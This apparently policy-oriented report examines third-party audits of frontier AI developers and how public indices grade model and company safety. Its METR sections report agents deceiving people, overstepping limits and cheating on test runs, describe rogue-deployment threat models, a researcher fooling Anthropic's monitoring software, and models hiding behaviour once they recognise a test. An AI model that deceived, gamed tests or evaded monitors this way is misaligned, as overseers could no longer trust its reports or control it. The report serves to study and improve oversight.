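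AAL-2 is the near-term goal for the companies closest to the state of the art. Their models probably bring the largest risks, so an auditor's mistake about them would do the most harm. AAL-2 also seemed achievable within months if developers and auditors invested in protecting secrets and standardising methods. AAL-3 looked very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible, so neither suited a near-term goal. Brundage and colleagues leave open which companies should count as most advanced. One possible test is whether a company has released a system in the past year that was no more than three months behind the best at the time.

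### METR's two exercises in 2026

METR assessed internal AI agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March 2026. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says the companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information, including how they used those models. METR wanted to know whether agents could start a "rogue deployment", in which a group of them runs autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It considered separately whether the agents were capable enough, whether they would try to do harm, and whether the companies' safeguards would stop them.

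METR tested capability with six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges. It found that agents could finish software projects that take human experts days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to check. The agents were much weaker at stealth, strategic judgement and anticipating an adversary.

On the second question, METR relied mostly on real incidents, some of which the companies had reported to it privately. Agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the work or appear to have finished it. But METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain lasting power.

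To test Anthropic's safeguards, a METR researcher spent weeks inside the company playing a misbehaving AI, and disabled or fooled the monitoring software with modest effort. The software did not check the researcher's notes, however, and METR thinks it would have caught the researcher almost immediately if it had. A real AI agent would have been easier to catch, because the best models of early 2026 had to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems, and monitors could check that reasoning. METR knew the models had this limitation partly from information about how the companies had built them, which testing through the public interface could not have revealed.

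METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal rogue deployment, but couldn't have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept one going against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months, so its conclusion gives no reassurance about December's much stronger models.

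Because METR let companies withdraw silently, readers can't know whether any companies besides the four named joined and then left. This option probably made it easier to recruit companies, since they could leave without bad publicity. But Brundage and colleagues want auditors to treat a company's refusal of access without adequate justification as evidence against it, and readers can't do the same with a withdrawal they never learn about. Before work began, METR could have published a list of the companies it had invited, though fewer might then have accepted.

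The second exercise was narrower and deeper. For about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, METR analysed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its employees. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR examined whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before and how much of any acceleration was due to AI.

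METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, and thought AI's own help explained much of the change. Its range was wide, at roughly 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR confidently ruled out growth in training compute as the explanation, and saw no bottleneck holding progress back. But it measured progress on well-specified tasks that a computer can grade, and messier work may not have sped up as much. Anthropic may also have understated its earlier progress, which would make the recent jump look bigger than it was.

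Outsiders can check only part of this reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

The deeper access let METR challenge Anthropic on a point that outsiders could hardly have contested. In August, Anthropic published a risk report with a section on AI that automates research. METR compared the public report with a private version and other internal data, and concluded that it understated how much progress was accelerating. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early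 warning threshold.

The autumn exercise comes close to AAL-2 in length and evidence, but it covered only one subject, and METR depended on data that Anthropic supplied. A similar audit of another subject, such as how well Anthropic guards its model weights, would have to start almost from scratch.

### What a clean test result is worth

Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, EconoTimes reports. But even when an expert runs a good test, a model's failure is hard to interpret. A model that breaks into a practice network during a test has shown that it can, but one that fails may lack the ability, or the testers may have given it poor instructions, unsuitable tools or too little time. A test score is therefore a lower bound on what a model can do, and the auditor has to argue separately for any claim about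 what it can't do.

Auditors also need to check how a model achieved a high score before counting it as evidence of ability. In its exercise early in the year, METR found that agents had cheated in some of the apparently successful runs on long tasks.

Auditors can make a claim that a model can't do something more believable by trying hard to prove it wrong. They can remove the safeguards, train the model on the task and let specialists help it. If it still falls far short, bad testing becomes a less likely explanation. They can also consider evidence from outside the test, as METR did with "noteworthy absences of evidence", which presumably means things that people would have noticed by then if agents had been more capable. Such evidence can justify a conclusion such as METR's that agents couldn't hide a large rogue deployment, although it doesn't prove it. METR says that the breadth of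 its analysis and the depth of its access let it state that limit without the caveats that earlier projects needed.

Auditing is harder if the model can tell that it is being tested. It might behave well until the test is over, or hide an ability that would alarm its developer. It is easy to underestimate how much this weakens the evidence from tests, so an example with made-up numbers is useful.

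Suppose auditors think there is a 10% chance that a model would sabotage its users' work. Their test catches 90% of such models, and honest models always pass. If the model passes, the chance that it is a saboteur falls from 10% to about 1%. Now suppose that a saboteur recognises the test 80% of the time and then behaves perfectly. If *r* is the chance that it recognises the test and *m* is the chance that it passes when it doesn't, its overall chance of passing is *r* + (1 − *r*)*m*, which is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 82%. A pass now lowers the chance that the model is a saboteur only from 10% to about 8%. A fail would still show that the model is a saboteur, because honest models always pass in this example.

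The size of *r* for real models is much less clear. METR reviewed a 2026 Anthropic report on sabotage risk, and PulseAugur, a site that summarises AI research by machine, lists a concern that test awareness might weaken alignment assessments as one of the main disagreements in that review. This is thin evidence about how often models notice a test, and it gives no rate to use in the formula. But the example shows why auditors should try to estimate *r* before they rely on a clean result.

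One remedy is to study how models behave when nobody is testing them, since ordinary work gives a model fewer cues that it is in a test. In early 2026 METR drew heavily on incidents from real use and put little weight on benchmarks of how models tend to behave or on staged demonstrations of misalignment. Auditors see only the incidents that somebody noticed and the company chose to share, which limits this evidence. Access to activations and checkpoints may also help, because auditors can look for signs that a model distinguishes the test from ordinary use, or that its good behaviour appeared only after training on similar tests.

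### The objection about the burden of proof

Some campaigners for stricter AI rules argue that outside testing puts the burden of proof on the wrong party. They say a company that might be building something catastrophic should have to prove that it is safe, but evaluators let the company carry on until somebody else shows that a particular model is dangerous. The lower-bound problem strengthens this objection, because a company that may proceed until a test finds a danger may also proceed when testers have missed one.

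This is a serious argument against such a rule but a weaker one against the tests. A government could use the same tests under the opposite rule and forbid a release until the developer has shown that the risk is low. American drug law has worked this way since 1962, requiring manufacturers to show through trials that a drug is safe and effective before they sell it. Someone still has to check that evidence. If nobody outside the AI companies could run or judge these tests, a law that put the burden on developers would have to rely on the developers' own results.

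Some outside reviews already put part of the burden of proof on the developer. In a risk report, the company has to argue that the risk is low, and the reviewer assesses whether the evidence supports that. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6, it read an unredacted version and assessed, among other things, whether the report gave enough information. In a review like this, missing evidence counts against the company, because the reviewer can reject its argument without proving that the model is dangerous. Treating a company's refusal to give access as evidence against it would have the same effect.

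The objection still has some force, because companies design these reports themselves. Cotra points out that companies do not normally make structured, standardised claims about safety that an outsider could cleanly verify or falsify. A law requiring developers to prove their models safe would first have to specify what they must prove. No audit will satisfy people who want proof beyond doubt before development continues, because even AAL-4 leaves some possibility of error.

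## How do public indices grade the risk of a model?

Most organisations that buy access to an AI model will never see the kind of evidence that METR saw at Anthropic, but any of them can look the model up in a public index. Some indices grade how the companies behave, while others test the models themselves. Test-based indices are fairly new. In *HELM Safety*, Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) complained that developers who published safety results generally used a narrow and idiosyncratic set of tests. Researchers had published 102 safety benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) since 2018, but only 12 were in use on the best models by March 2024. Kaiyom and colleagues tested 24 models on the same five benchmarks so that readers could compare the results directly.

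### From a list of hazards to a grade

AILuminate is a convenient index to examine because its maker, MLCommons, a consortium of technology companies and academics, explains most of the steps. The named grades in *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* are for models from 2024 and are now out of date, but they show how the method works.

The makers of an index first choose which hazards to test. AILuminate covers twelve, including indiscriminate weapons, self-harm, defamation and unqualified medical or financial advice. It only tests what a chatbot writes, so a model that deleted a customer's files while working as an agent would lose no marks. The makers must also decide whether to penalise excessive caution. A chatbot that refused every request would presumably do very well on AILuminate, even though it would be useless. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks models,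 tries to avoid this problem in the Safety Index it launched on 1 December. The index combines five evaluations to measure how well models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones (*Toward a safer future*, Artificial Analysis, 2026).

MLCommons has 12,000 public prompts per language for practice and another 12,000 private ones for the official test. Private prompts are harder to train on, but outsiders can't check them for bad questions. An index maker that has both kinds can compare models' scores on them. When Artificial Analysis did this for 86 models on its knowledge test in October 2026, the average scores on public and private questions differed by only 0.2 points, so the models had apparently gained little from any exposure to the public ones.

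The testers then run the models under settings that differ between tests. AILuminate records one reply to each prompt, with no follow-up. Other tests vary how long a model can reason, which can change its score, so a careful index lists each setting separately.

There are far too many replies for people to read, so MLCommons uses a group of AI models tuned to judge them. The judges' mistakes matter most when bad replies are rare. A system earns AILuminate's top grade, "Excellent", if fewer than 0.1% of its replies break the rules, which is fewer than 12 in 12,000. If the judges wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 200 (a hypothetical rate), even a system that broke no rules would be marked down for 60 violations and miss the grade. MLCommons warns that the judges' error rates in its newer jailbreak benchmark, which tests whether models resist tricks for getting past their safeguards, are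 not yet suitable for high-stakes decisions.

A raw count of violations is hard to interpret, so AILuminate grades a system mostly by comparing its count with a reference. MLCommons sets the reference by combining the results of the two safest models that anyone can download and that have fewer than 15 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). A system is "Good" if it has between half and one and a half times as many violations as the reference, "Very Good" if it has fewer, "Fair" if it has more, and "Poor" if it has more than three times as many. A grade of "Good" therefore means roughly "as safe as the best small open models". It doesn't establish that a system is safe enough for a bank's customers, and MLCommons says that a good grade does not make a system free of risk.

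Then the makers weight the results and add them up. AILuminate's overall grade depends on the percentage of all replies that break the rules. If every violation counts equally, a reply that helps someone build a weapon lowers the grade as much as a stock tip without a disclaimer.

Finally, the indices divide their scores into grades, so a small difference in score can change a model's grade. In preliminary results from early 2026, EuroSafeAI's *Safe AI Certificate for Europe and Humanity* gives Claude Sonnet 4.6 an A for 81 points, and gives Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Mini a B for 79 and 74. Opus is closer to Sonnet than to GPT-5.4 Mini, but a reader who sees only the letters would think it was closer to GPT-5.4 Mini.

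### RiskRubric, a report card for security teams

RiskRubric is for corporate security staff who have to approve or reject a model. The Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit that promotes good security practice, launched it in 2025 with three security vendors. According to Harmonic Security's *Introducing RiskRubric* (2025), Noma brought expertise in red-teaming and classifying risks, Haize Labs provided infrastructure, and Harmonic contributed its experience helping companies adopt AI securely.

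RiskRubric covered more than 40 models at launch. According to *Announcing RiskRubric.ai* (Sima, 2025), testers ran over 1,000 reliability prompts and over 200 adversarial prompts on each model and reviewed its published documentation. They scored each model on six "pillars", combined the pillar scores into a total from 0 to 100, and converted the total into a grade from A to F. *RiskRubric Updates* (Catteddu, 2026) gives the original pillar weights and the ones the alliance announced in June 2026.

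| Pillar | What the testers check | Weight at launch | Weight announced in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Published data sources, training disclosures, licence terms | 15% | 16% |
| Reliability | How much answers vary when prompts are repeated | 20% | 16% |
| Security | Resistance to jailbreaks, hostile code and inputs that override the model's instructions | 25% | 20% |
| Privacy | Requests for personal data, leaks of training data | 20% | 16% |
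| Safety | Whether filters for harmful content withstand attack | 15% | 16% |
| Reputation | The model's history and improvement over time | 5% | Dropped |
| Excessive agency | Whether the service stays within its scope | Not included | 16% |

The names of the pillars can mislead a buyer who cares about wrong answers and checks only the Reliability score. Reliability, as Sima describes it, is about consistency, so a model that gave the same wrong answer every time could score well. False statements count under Safety, where *RiskRubric* (Reavis, 2025) lists misinformation as one of the indicators.

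Reavis expects security teams to consider more than the letter grade. A low transparency score might lead a team to monitor the model more closely, and a weakness to malicious inputs might lead it to screen what users type. The testers also record transcripts of successful attacks, which are probably more useful than the grade to an engineer trying to prevent further attacks.

The 2026 revision replaces Reputation because it mixed up the vendor's track record with the model's behaviour. The new index will also accept scores from several organisations, starting with Deloitte Italy, PointGuard and Tumeryk, instead of relying on a single evaluation engine, or "scanner", as the original did. The alliance scheduled the new platform for the third quarter of 2026.

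Each new score will come with a confidence index based on how many scanners contributed to it. This seems an incomplete measure of confidence, because the count is the same whether three scanners agree or disagree badly, and a reader should be less confident when they disagree.

### How weights decide the ranking

The weights an index gives its pillars can change which of two models ranks higher, even when the models stay the same. Suppose model X scores 90 on security and 60 on reliability, while model Y scores 70 and 85. If both pillars count equally, Y leads 77.5 to 75. If security counts for 70% and reliability for 30%, X leads 81 to 74.5.

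X and Y switch order when security makes up more than five ninths (about 56%) of the combined weight of security and reliability. RiskRubric's original weights, 25% for security and 20% for reliability, happen to give exactly that share, as do its new weights of 20% and 16%. If X and Y scored the same on everything else, they would tie under both versions, and any change in the ratio of the two weights would put one ahead.

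A weighted average also lets a strength in one area offset a serious weakness in another. With RiskRubric's launch weights, a model that scored 90 on five pillars and 30 on Safety would average 81. A company that wants a chatbot for teenagers should probably reject that model, but might not notice the problem from the total score.

Equal weights don't avoid the choice. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that does research and advocacy on AI risks, takes a plain average of six tests in its Risk Index. The scale runs from 0 to 100, and lower is safer. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* describes the tests, which measure:

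- how useful the model is for biology questions that could serve good or bad ends;
- how easily attackers can jailbreak it when it works as an agent;
- how overconfident it is on difficult academic questions;
- how readily it gives deliberately false answers under pressure;
- how much it schemes and exploits others in text-based scenarios;
- how often it chooses to do harm in text-based adventure games.

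Overconfidence about academic questions therefore counts as much as help with dangerous biology. Someone worried about pandemics would probably give biology more weight, while someone who runs a tutoring service might give it less.

In December 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest score, 33.6, and Gemini 3 Pro came ninth. Newer models have since replaced both, so these results are no guide to what to buy now. The score is also hard to interpret because it averages the success rate of attacks with errors of confidence and behaviour in games, so it isn't the probability of any one event. It supports little more than the claim that one model did better than another on this set of tests.

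### What the "hallucination rate" measures

A measure with only one component has no weights, but its definition can still mislead. Artificial Analysis publishes a "hallucination rate" that measures how often a model guesses when it doesn't know the answer, though most people would take it to mean the share of answers that are false.

The rate comes from a knowledge test called AA-Omniscience. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe the original version, which had 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics from law to software. The models had no search tools, and their instructions said that it was better to decline than to answer wrongly. Another AI model then sorted the answers into correct, partially correct, incorrect and not attempted. The rate is

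incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted).

Correct answers do not appear in this formula at all. To find the share of all questions that a model gets wrong, a reader has to multiply the hallucination rate by the share of questions the model failed to get right:

wrong answers = (1 − accuracy) × hallucination rate.

A hypothetical model with 95% accuracy and a hallucination rate of 59% answers 5% × 59%, or 2.95%, of questions wrongly. A second with 50% accuracy and a rate of 11% answers 50% × 11%, or 5.5%, wrongly. The first model gives about half as many wrong answers as the second, despite its much higher hallucination rate.

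In the current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2 at its highest setting leads with 79% accuracy and a net score of 67. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so Fable must have answered about 12% of the questions wrongly. Its hallucination rate is that 12% as a share of the 21% it didn't get right, or about 57%. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at a medium setting has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. It therefore answered at most about 4% of all the questions wrongly, but it also answered fewer correctly than Fable. A researcher who checks every claim might prefer Fable, while a company that sends answers straight to customers might prefer Carbon.

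Small models can do well on this measure by declining often. LFM3-1.7B has the third-lowest rate, at 8%, and in September 2026 an even smaller model had the lowest, at 1%. A program that replied "I don't know" to every question would have a perfect rate of 0%. Its net score would be 0, which Jackson and colleagues acknowledge would have placed it fourth among the 36 models they first tested. A model that knows little can also have a fairly low rate and still give many wrong answers. In that first round, Claude 4.5 Haiku had a rate of 26% but an accuracy of only 16%, so it answered about 22% of the questions incorrectly, more than it answered correctly.

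The rate is still useful because knowing when not to answer is a valuable ability, and accuracy alone would encourage models to guess. But the rate should appear next to accuracy. Artificial Analysis (2026) did this in September when it reported that GPT-6 Astra "hallucinates half as much" as its predecessor. The rate had fallen from 92% to 51% and accuracy had not fallen, so the number of wrong answers had dropped by nearly half.

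Attack tests can also mislead, because attackers can try more than once. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from Gray Swan, an AI security company, reports the chance that a single attempt breaks a model's safeguards. For help with chemical weapons, that chance in November 2026 was 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra. If each attempt were independent, ten attempts would succeed at least once about 44% of the time against Neon and 13% against Astra. These figures are only rough guides, since attackers learn from their failures and a model may resist the same trick every time.

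### One grade or several scores

The four main measures don't even agree on whether a high number is good.

| Measure | Form of the result | Better when | How the results combine |
|---|---|---|---|
| RiskRubric | 0–100, then A to F | Higher | Weighted average, with most weight on security |
| AILuminate | Five grades, Poor to Excellent | Higher | Share of replies that break the rules, mostly compared with a reference |
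| Center for AI Safety's Risk Index | 0–100 | Lower | Plain average of six tests |
| Artificial Analysis's hallucination rate | 0–100% | Lower | One result from one test |

The main argument for a single grade is that people need simple answers. A security team considering forty models may have nobody who knows what a 6% jailbreak rate implies, but letter grades let it rule out the worst ones in an afternoon. A single grade also makes it harder for developers to cherry-pick, because when an index publishes 17 separate results, nearly every company can find one to boast about. And the index's makers have to say openly what they think matters most, whereas readers of a long table will apply their own weights without noticing.

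One reason to score qualities separately is that models are rarely good at all of them. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) cites recent studies in which training to improve one quality, such as safety, fairness or privacy, consistently made others worse. If that holds widely, an average score may barely change when a developer trades privacy for safety, even though the loss of privacy could matter a great deal to a hospital.

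Separate scores can also keep meaningful units. FAR.AI's leaderboard estimates what it would cost an attacker to reliably jailbreak a model into helping with a chemical, biological or cyber attack. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that jailbreaking Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro cost under $300 each in July, while the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held. A manager with no technical training can see why $300 is too little, but it is much harder to say what is wrong with a grade of C.

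Separate scores are better than a single grade for a buyer who already knows what the model is for. The buyer can set a minimum for each hazard that matters and compare only the models that pass. In the earlier example, a company that required at least 65 for reliability would reject model X whatever its security score, and would not need to decide how to weight the two. A single grade is still useful for drawing up a shortlist, provided the separate scores are published with it. RiskRubric does publish a rating for each pillar, so most of the harm comes from people who quote only the letter grade.

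Even when an index scores each hazard separately, its makers still have to choose the hazards and the minimum scores. If they test five kinds of cyberattack and one kind of fraud, they suggest to readers that cyberattacks are the greater concern.

### What the makers of indices sell

An auditor paid by a developer has a reason to be lenient. Many index makers have a different incentive, because they sell protection against the risks they measure. Harmonic sells software that controls how employees use AI, and it advertised this on the same page where it announced RiskRubric. F5, another security vendor, runs its *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* with its own red-teaming product. Such companies gain little from favouring one model over another, but they benefit if buyers think models in general are dangerous without extra protection. They may also emphasise the hazards their products address. This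 is a good reason to ask why prompt attacks and data leaks get so much attention, although both are serious problems for most companies.

A vendor that sells the assessments has a more awkward conflict of interest. CIO Influence's *Tumeryk Partners with Cloud Security Alliance, Co-Authors Industry AI Risk Framework*, a company announcement, says that Tumeryk's chief executive co-wrote the concept paper for the new RiskRubric and worked on its scoring. Tumeryk is also an official scanner and offers RiskRubric assessments to AI developers and other companies, so it could grade its own customers by a method it helped write.

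As safeguards, the Cloud Security Alliance governs the method itself and requires scanners to keep their raw test results for audit, produce reasonably stable scores, and disclose when they are scoring their own or an affiliate's products. The requirements Catteddu lists don't mention paying customers, but the disclosure rule could easily be extended to them. If the alliance showed each scanner's score separately, readers could also see whether one consistently scored more leniently than the others.

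Some conflicts of interest involve the companies that make models. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) launched a Cyber Index whose partners include IBM and Nvidia, which also build AI models. The index uses both open benchmarks and ones that partners contributed. A company that contributes a benchmark knows it unusually well and would naturally offer one on which it expects to score well. Zico Kolter, a co-founder of Gray Swan, joined OpenAI's board in 2024, and OpenAI's latest model did better than Google's on Gray Swan's chemical test. That doesn't show bias, and testers have good reasons to work with people who understand the models. But these ties make a second opinion from an unconnected group more valuable.

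The choice of judge can also raise the question. Jackson and colleagues used one of Google's models to grade every model's answers, including those of other Google models. They had a good reason, since this model agreed with human graders better than the three alternatives they tried. They named those alternatives and released some of the questions, so outsiders could run a similar comparison.

Nonprofits that make indices have interests too. The Center for AI Safety asked for donations in the newsletter that introduced its index, and a group that campaigns about AI risk gains from public concern about it. The index that most deserves suspicion is probably one whose maker charges the companies it grades and doesn't say which ones have paid.

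### What a model's score leaves out

AILuminate's results show that a model's score doesn't necessarily apply to a product that uses the model. MLCommons graded two models from the French developer Mistral, Ministral 8B and Mistral Large, "Fair" when it tested them on their own. It graded both "Good" when a fairly simple filter was added to their output.

The system around a model can also increase the risk. A chatbot that reads customers' emails might follow malicious instructions hidden in one of them, and if it can also issue refunds, the mistake costs money. AILuminate would not reveal this because it tests models with single prompts. Catteddu gives the same reason for extending RiskRubric to agents and to the servers that connect models to tools, arguing that checking only the model leaves much of what an attacker could target unmeasured. F5 likewise has one score for the model and another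 for how it holds up in multi-step agent scenarios. This is an improvement, but a deployer's agent will have different tools and permissions from those in F5's scenarios.

MLCommons designed AILuminate's main benchmark around users with malicious or vulnerable intent and, at most, moderate knowledge, so its grades also don't show how a system handles more determined users. When MLCommons later tried jailbreaks on 39 systems, none was graded better than "Good". It withheld the systems' names, as it does for benchmarks still in development, so buyers can't look up which ones performed best.

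The hallucination test also differs slightly from the bank's intended use in the earlier example, because the test forbids tools, while the bank's chatbot will look up fees in a price list. A model that knows few facts could do this job well if it reads the list carefully. The hallucination rate is still relevant when a fee is missing from the list, because a model that tends to guess may invent one. The bank can check for this by removing a few fees from the list and asking the chatbot about them.

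## How do public indices grade the companies that build the models?

A second family of indices grades developers on matters such as whether they would delay a dangerous model, protect an employee who reported a problem, or keep a promise they made two years ago. A bank can't test for these things the way it can test, in an afternoon, whether its chatbot invents missing fees. The makers of these indices mostly read what the companies publish, and some also send the companies questionnaires.

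### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, grades nine companies. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Its staff collected evidence up to 3 June from company documents, news reports and other groups' benchmark results. They also sent out a survey of 35 questions, which Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered. The evidence covers 37 indicators in six domains:

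- Risk Assessment (6 indicators), such as tests for dangerous capabilities and outside review of those tests;
- Current Harms (9), such as benchmark scores, serious incidents and military use;
- Safety Frameworks (4), on the company's written policy for managing extreme risks;
- Existential Safety (4), on plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities;
- Governance and Accountability (4), such as legal structure and protection for whistleblowers;
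- Information Sharing (10), such as publishing the model's standing instructions and taking part in debates on AI laws.

Seven outside experts in machine learning and governance then graded the companies against absolute standards, not against each other. Each expert graded only the domains that matched their expertise and decided how much each indicator should count. The institute averaged the experts' grades in each domain, then averaged the six domains. An A is worth 4.0, a C 2.0 and an F 0. The table also gives the scores from the previous December's edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025).

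| Company | Overall grade | Score, July 2026 | Score, December 2025 | Risk Assessment | Current Harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | 2.67 | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | 2.31 | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | 2.08 | C+ | C |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | 1.10 | D+ | D- |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | 1.12 | F | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | 0.98 | F | C- |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | 1.17 | D- | F |
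| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | 1.02 | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | Not graded | F | F |

OpenAI's score fell by 0.03, which lowered its grade from C+ to C because a C+ starts at 2.3. OpenAI's grade still appears as a C+ in one place in the index's text. Existential Safety was the weakest domain, and no company got more than a D+ for it. In early December 2026, the summer edition was still the newest one listed on the Future of Life Institute's home page.

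The experts found that almost no company had a genuinely independent review of its safety evaluations. They wrote that Anthropic had "no independent audit and minimal external footprint" and that Google DeepMind had "no formal audit". METR had reviewed one of Anthropic's risk reports in 2025, so the experts apparently wanted more than a critique of a document the company had written. They also worried that OpenAI and Google DeepMind offered to pay their external testers. OpenAI disclosed that external testing finished only after "some period of broad internal use", so it came too late to prevent any harm the model might already have done inside the company. This was the situation in early June, before METR began working inside Anthropic and before OpenAI's pilot with four assessors.

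### Scoring the safety frameworks

The institute took its indicators for safety frameworks from SaferAI, a nonprofit that specialises in risk management. A safety framework is a developer's policy for identifying, measuring and limiting catastrophic risks. SaferAI's own study, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), scored the frameworks of twelve companies that had promised at a summit in Seoul in 2024 to publish one.

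The study used 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They cover how a company identifies risks, how it analyses them, how it reduces them and who is in charge, with equal weight for each of the four parts. A framework scores 0% on a criterion it doesn't mention, 10% for a bare acknowledgement, 25% for a partial treatment, and so on up to 100%. A commitment worded "we will" scores higher than one worded "we may consider". Two researchers did the initial scoring, and two others checked all of it for consistency. The study includes the quotations and reasoning behind each of the 780 scores, so readers can see exactly where they disagree.

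Anthropic came first with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. G42, from the United Arab Emirates, got 24%, Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while Cohere came last with 8%. The median was 18%. SaferAI discloses that it helped write G42's framework, so readers may want to be a little more sceptical of G42's third place.

These percentages measure a company's written commitments against a deliberately ambitious standard, so Anthropic's 34% doesn't mean that it does a third of what it should. It is more useful to compare a company's commitments with what its rivals already promise. A company that copied its competitors' best provision on every criterion would score 51%, nearly three times the median.

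The gap is widest for governance, where a company that copied the best provisions would score 75% but the median is 20%. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer is 0%, and only Anthropic documented a similar position. Seven of the twelve companies scored 0% on involving internal auditors. Appointing a risk officer requires no scientific breakthrough, unlike predicting a future model's abilities, so these zeros are harder to excuse than most. No company reached 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, but companies can fairly say that nobody yet knows how to measure some of these risks well.

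The scores are also ageing. Stelling and colleagues scored the Anthropic framework of May 2025, which the company replaced in February 2026.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the latest edition, scores 13 companies on how much information they publish. A company gets one point for each of 100 items it adequately discloses, including the sources of its training data, the water used in training, and its protections for whistleblowers. IBM scored 95, xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14, and the mean was about 41.

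Disclosure about risk was patchy. Four of the 13 companies evaluated risks before release and published the results when the model came out. Five named the outside parties they contracted to evaluate risks. Only IBM published the code and prompts that an outsider would need to repeat its risk tests.

The mean had been 58 a year earlier, but much of the fall may come from harder questions. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* mentions the change in criteria when it reports the drop. Wan and colleagues wrote 55 new indicators and kept only nine unchanged. They also graded a different set of companies. Still, some companies did become more secretive. AI21 Labs, for example, published its training compute and energy use in 2024 but withheld both in 2025. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the share of contacted companies that agreed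 to submit a report also fell, from 74% to 30%.

### Disclosure and conduct

A company can raise its transparency score without becoming any safer. Between 2023 and 2024 the mean score on the Transparency Index rose from 37 to 58, largely because companies disclosed information they had previously kept private. Several earned a point by clarifying that they didn't use human labour to create training data, which is useful to know but didn't require them to change their practices.

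A company can also publish a promise and break it. xAI committed in its framework to share evaluation results, but then released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers normally report them. The AI Safety Index's experts considered Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable but marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. When the institute published the index's December 2025 edition, Cumming (2025) welcomed five companies' participation in the survey as "a win for transparency", but the article was headlined *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*.

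Stelling and colleagues accept that their scores could overrate a company with good documents and poor follow-through, and underrate one with good practices that it barely describes. They argue that outsiders can't tell such companies apart without an independent audit. The AI Safety Index reflects conduct somewhat better because its experts also consider incidents, lawsuits and the treatment of employees, but even they have to assume that official company reports are truthful.

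The best defence of grading documents is that outsiders can see when a company retreats from a written promise. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports the index's finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development. This could be detected only because the commitments were in writing. A company that makes no promises avoids this embarrassment, so it seems right for an index to penalise it for making none.

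### How far the graders agree

The AI Safety Index doesn't show how much its experts disagreed, because the institute keeps their individual grades confidential. A C could mean that every expert gave a C, or that some gave an A and others an F. One severe grader can also noticeably change the average in such a small group. If four experts gave a domain a B and a fifth gave it an F, the average would be 2.4, a C+, instead of the 3.0, a B, it would have been if all five had given a B. The institute acknowledges a tension between letting experts use their judgement and keeping them consistent. It could publish the range of grades in each domain without naming anyone, so that readers could see where the experts disagreed.

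It is easier for scorers to agree on a yes-or-no question, such as whether a company has published something, than on whether its plan is any good. Two members of the Transparency Index team scored every item separately and agreed 89.4% of the time. Some of that agreement is due to chance. The mean score before companies responded was about 31 points out of 100, and two people who each awarded 31 points at random would agree on about 57% of the items. The actual rate is still much higher.

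Indices can also disagree with each other. SaferAI put Meta's framework a point above Google DeepMind's, partly because Google used phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". The Future of Life Institute's experts, who saw later versions, gave Google DeepMind's framework a C and Meta's a C-. Neither gap is large enough to matter to a buyer. Both groups ranked Anthropic and OpenAI highest. However, the experts relied partly on SaferAI's indicators and evidence, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than two independent studies would provide.

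### When a company says nothing

DeepSeek scored 32 on the Transparency Index, one point more than Meta, but the Future of Life Institute gave DeepSeek an F and Meta a D+. DeepSeek had published much about how it built its model but gave the institute's experts little or nothing to assess on risk. Its F for Risk Assessment therefore doesn't show that it runs no safety tests.

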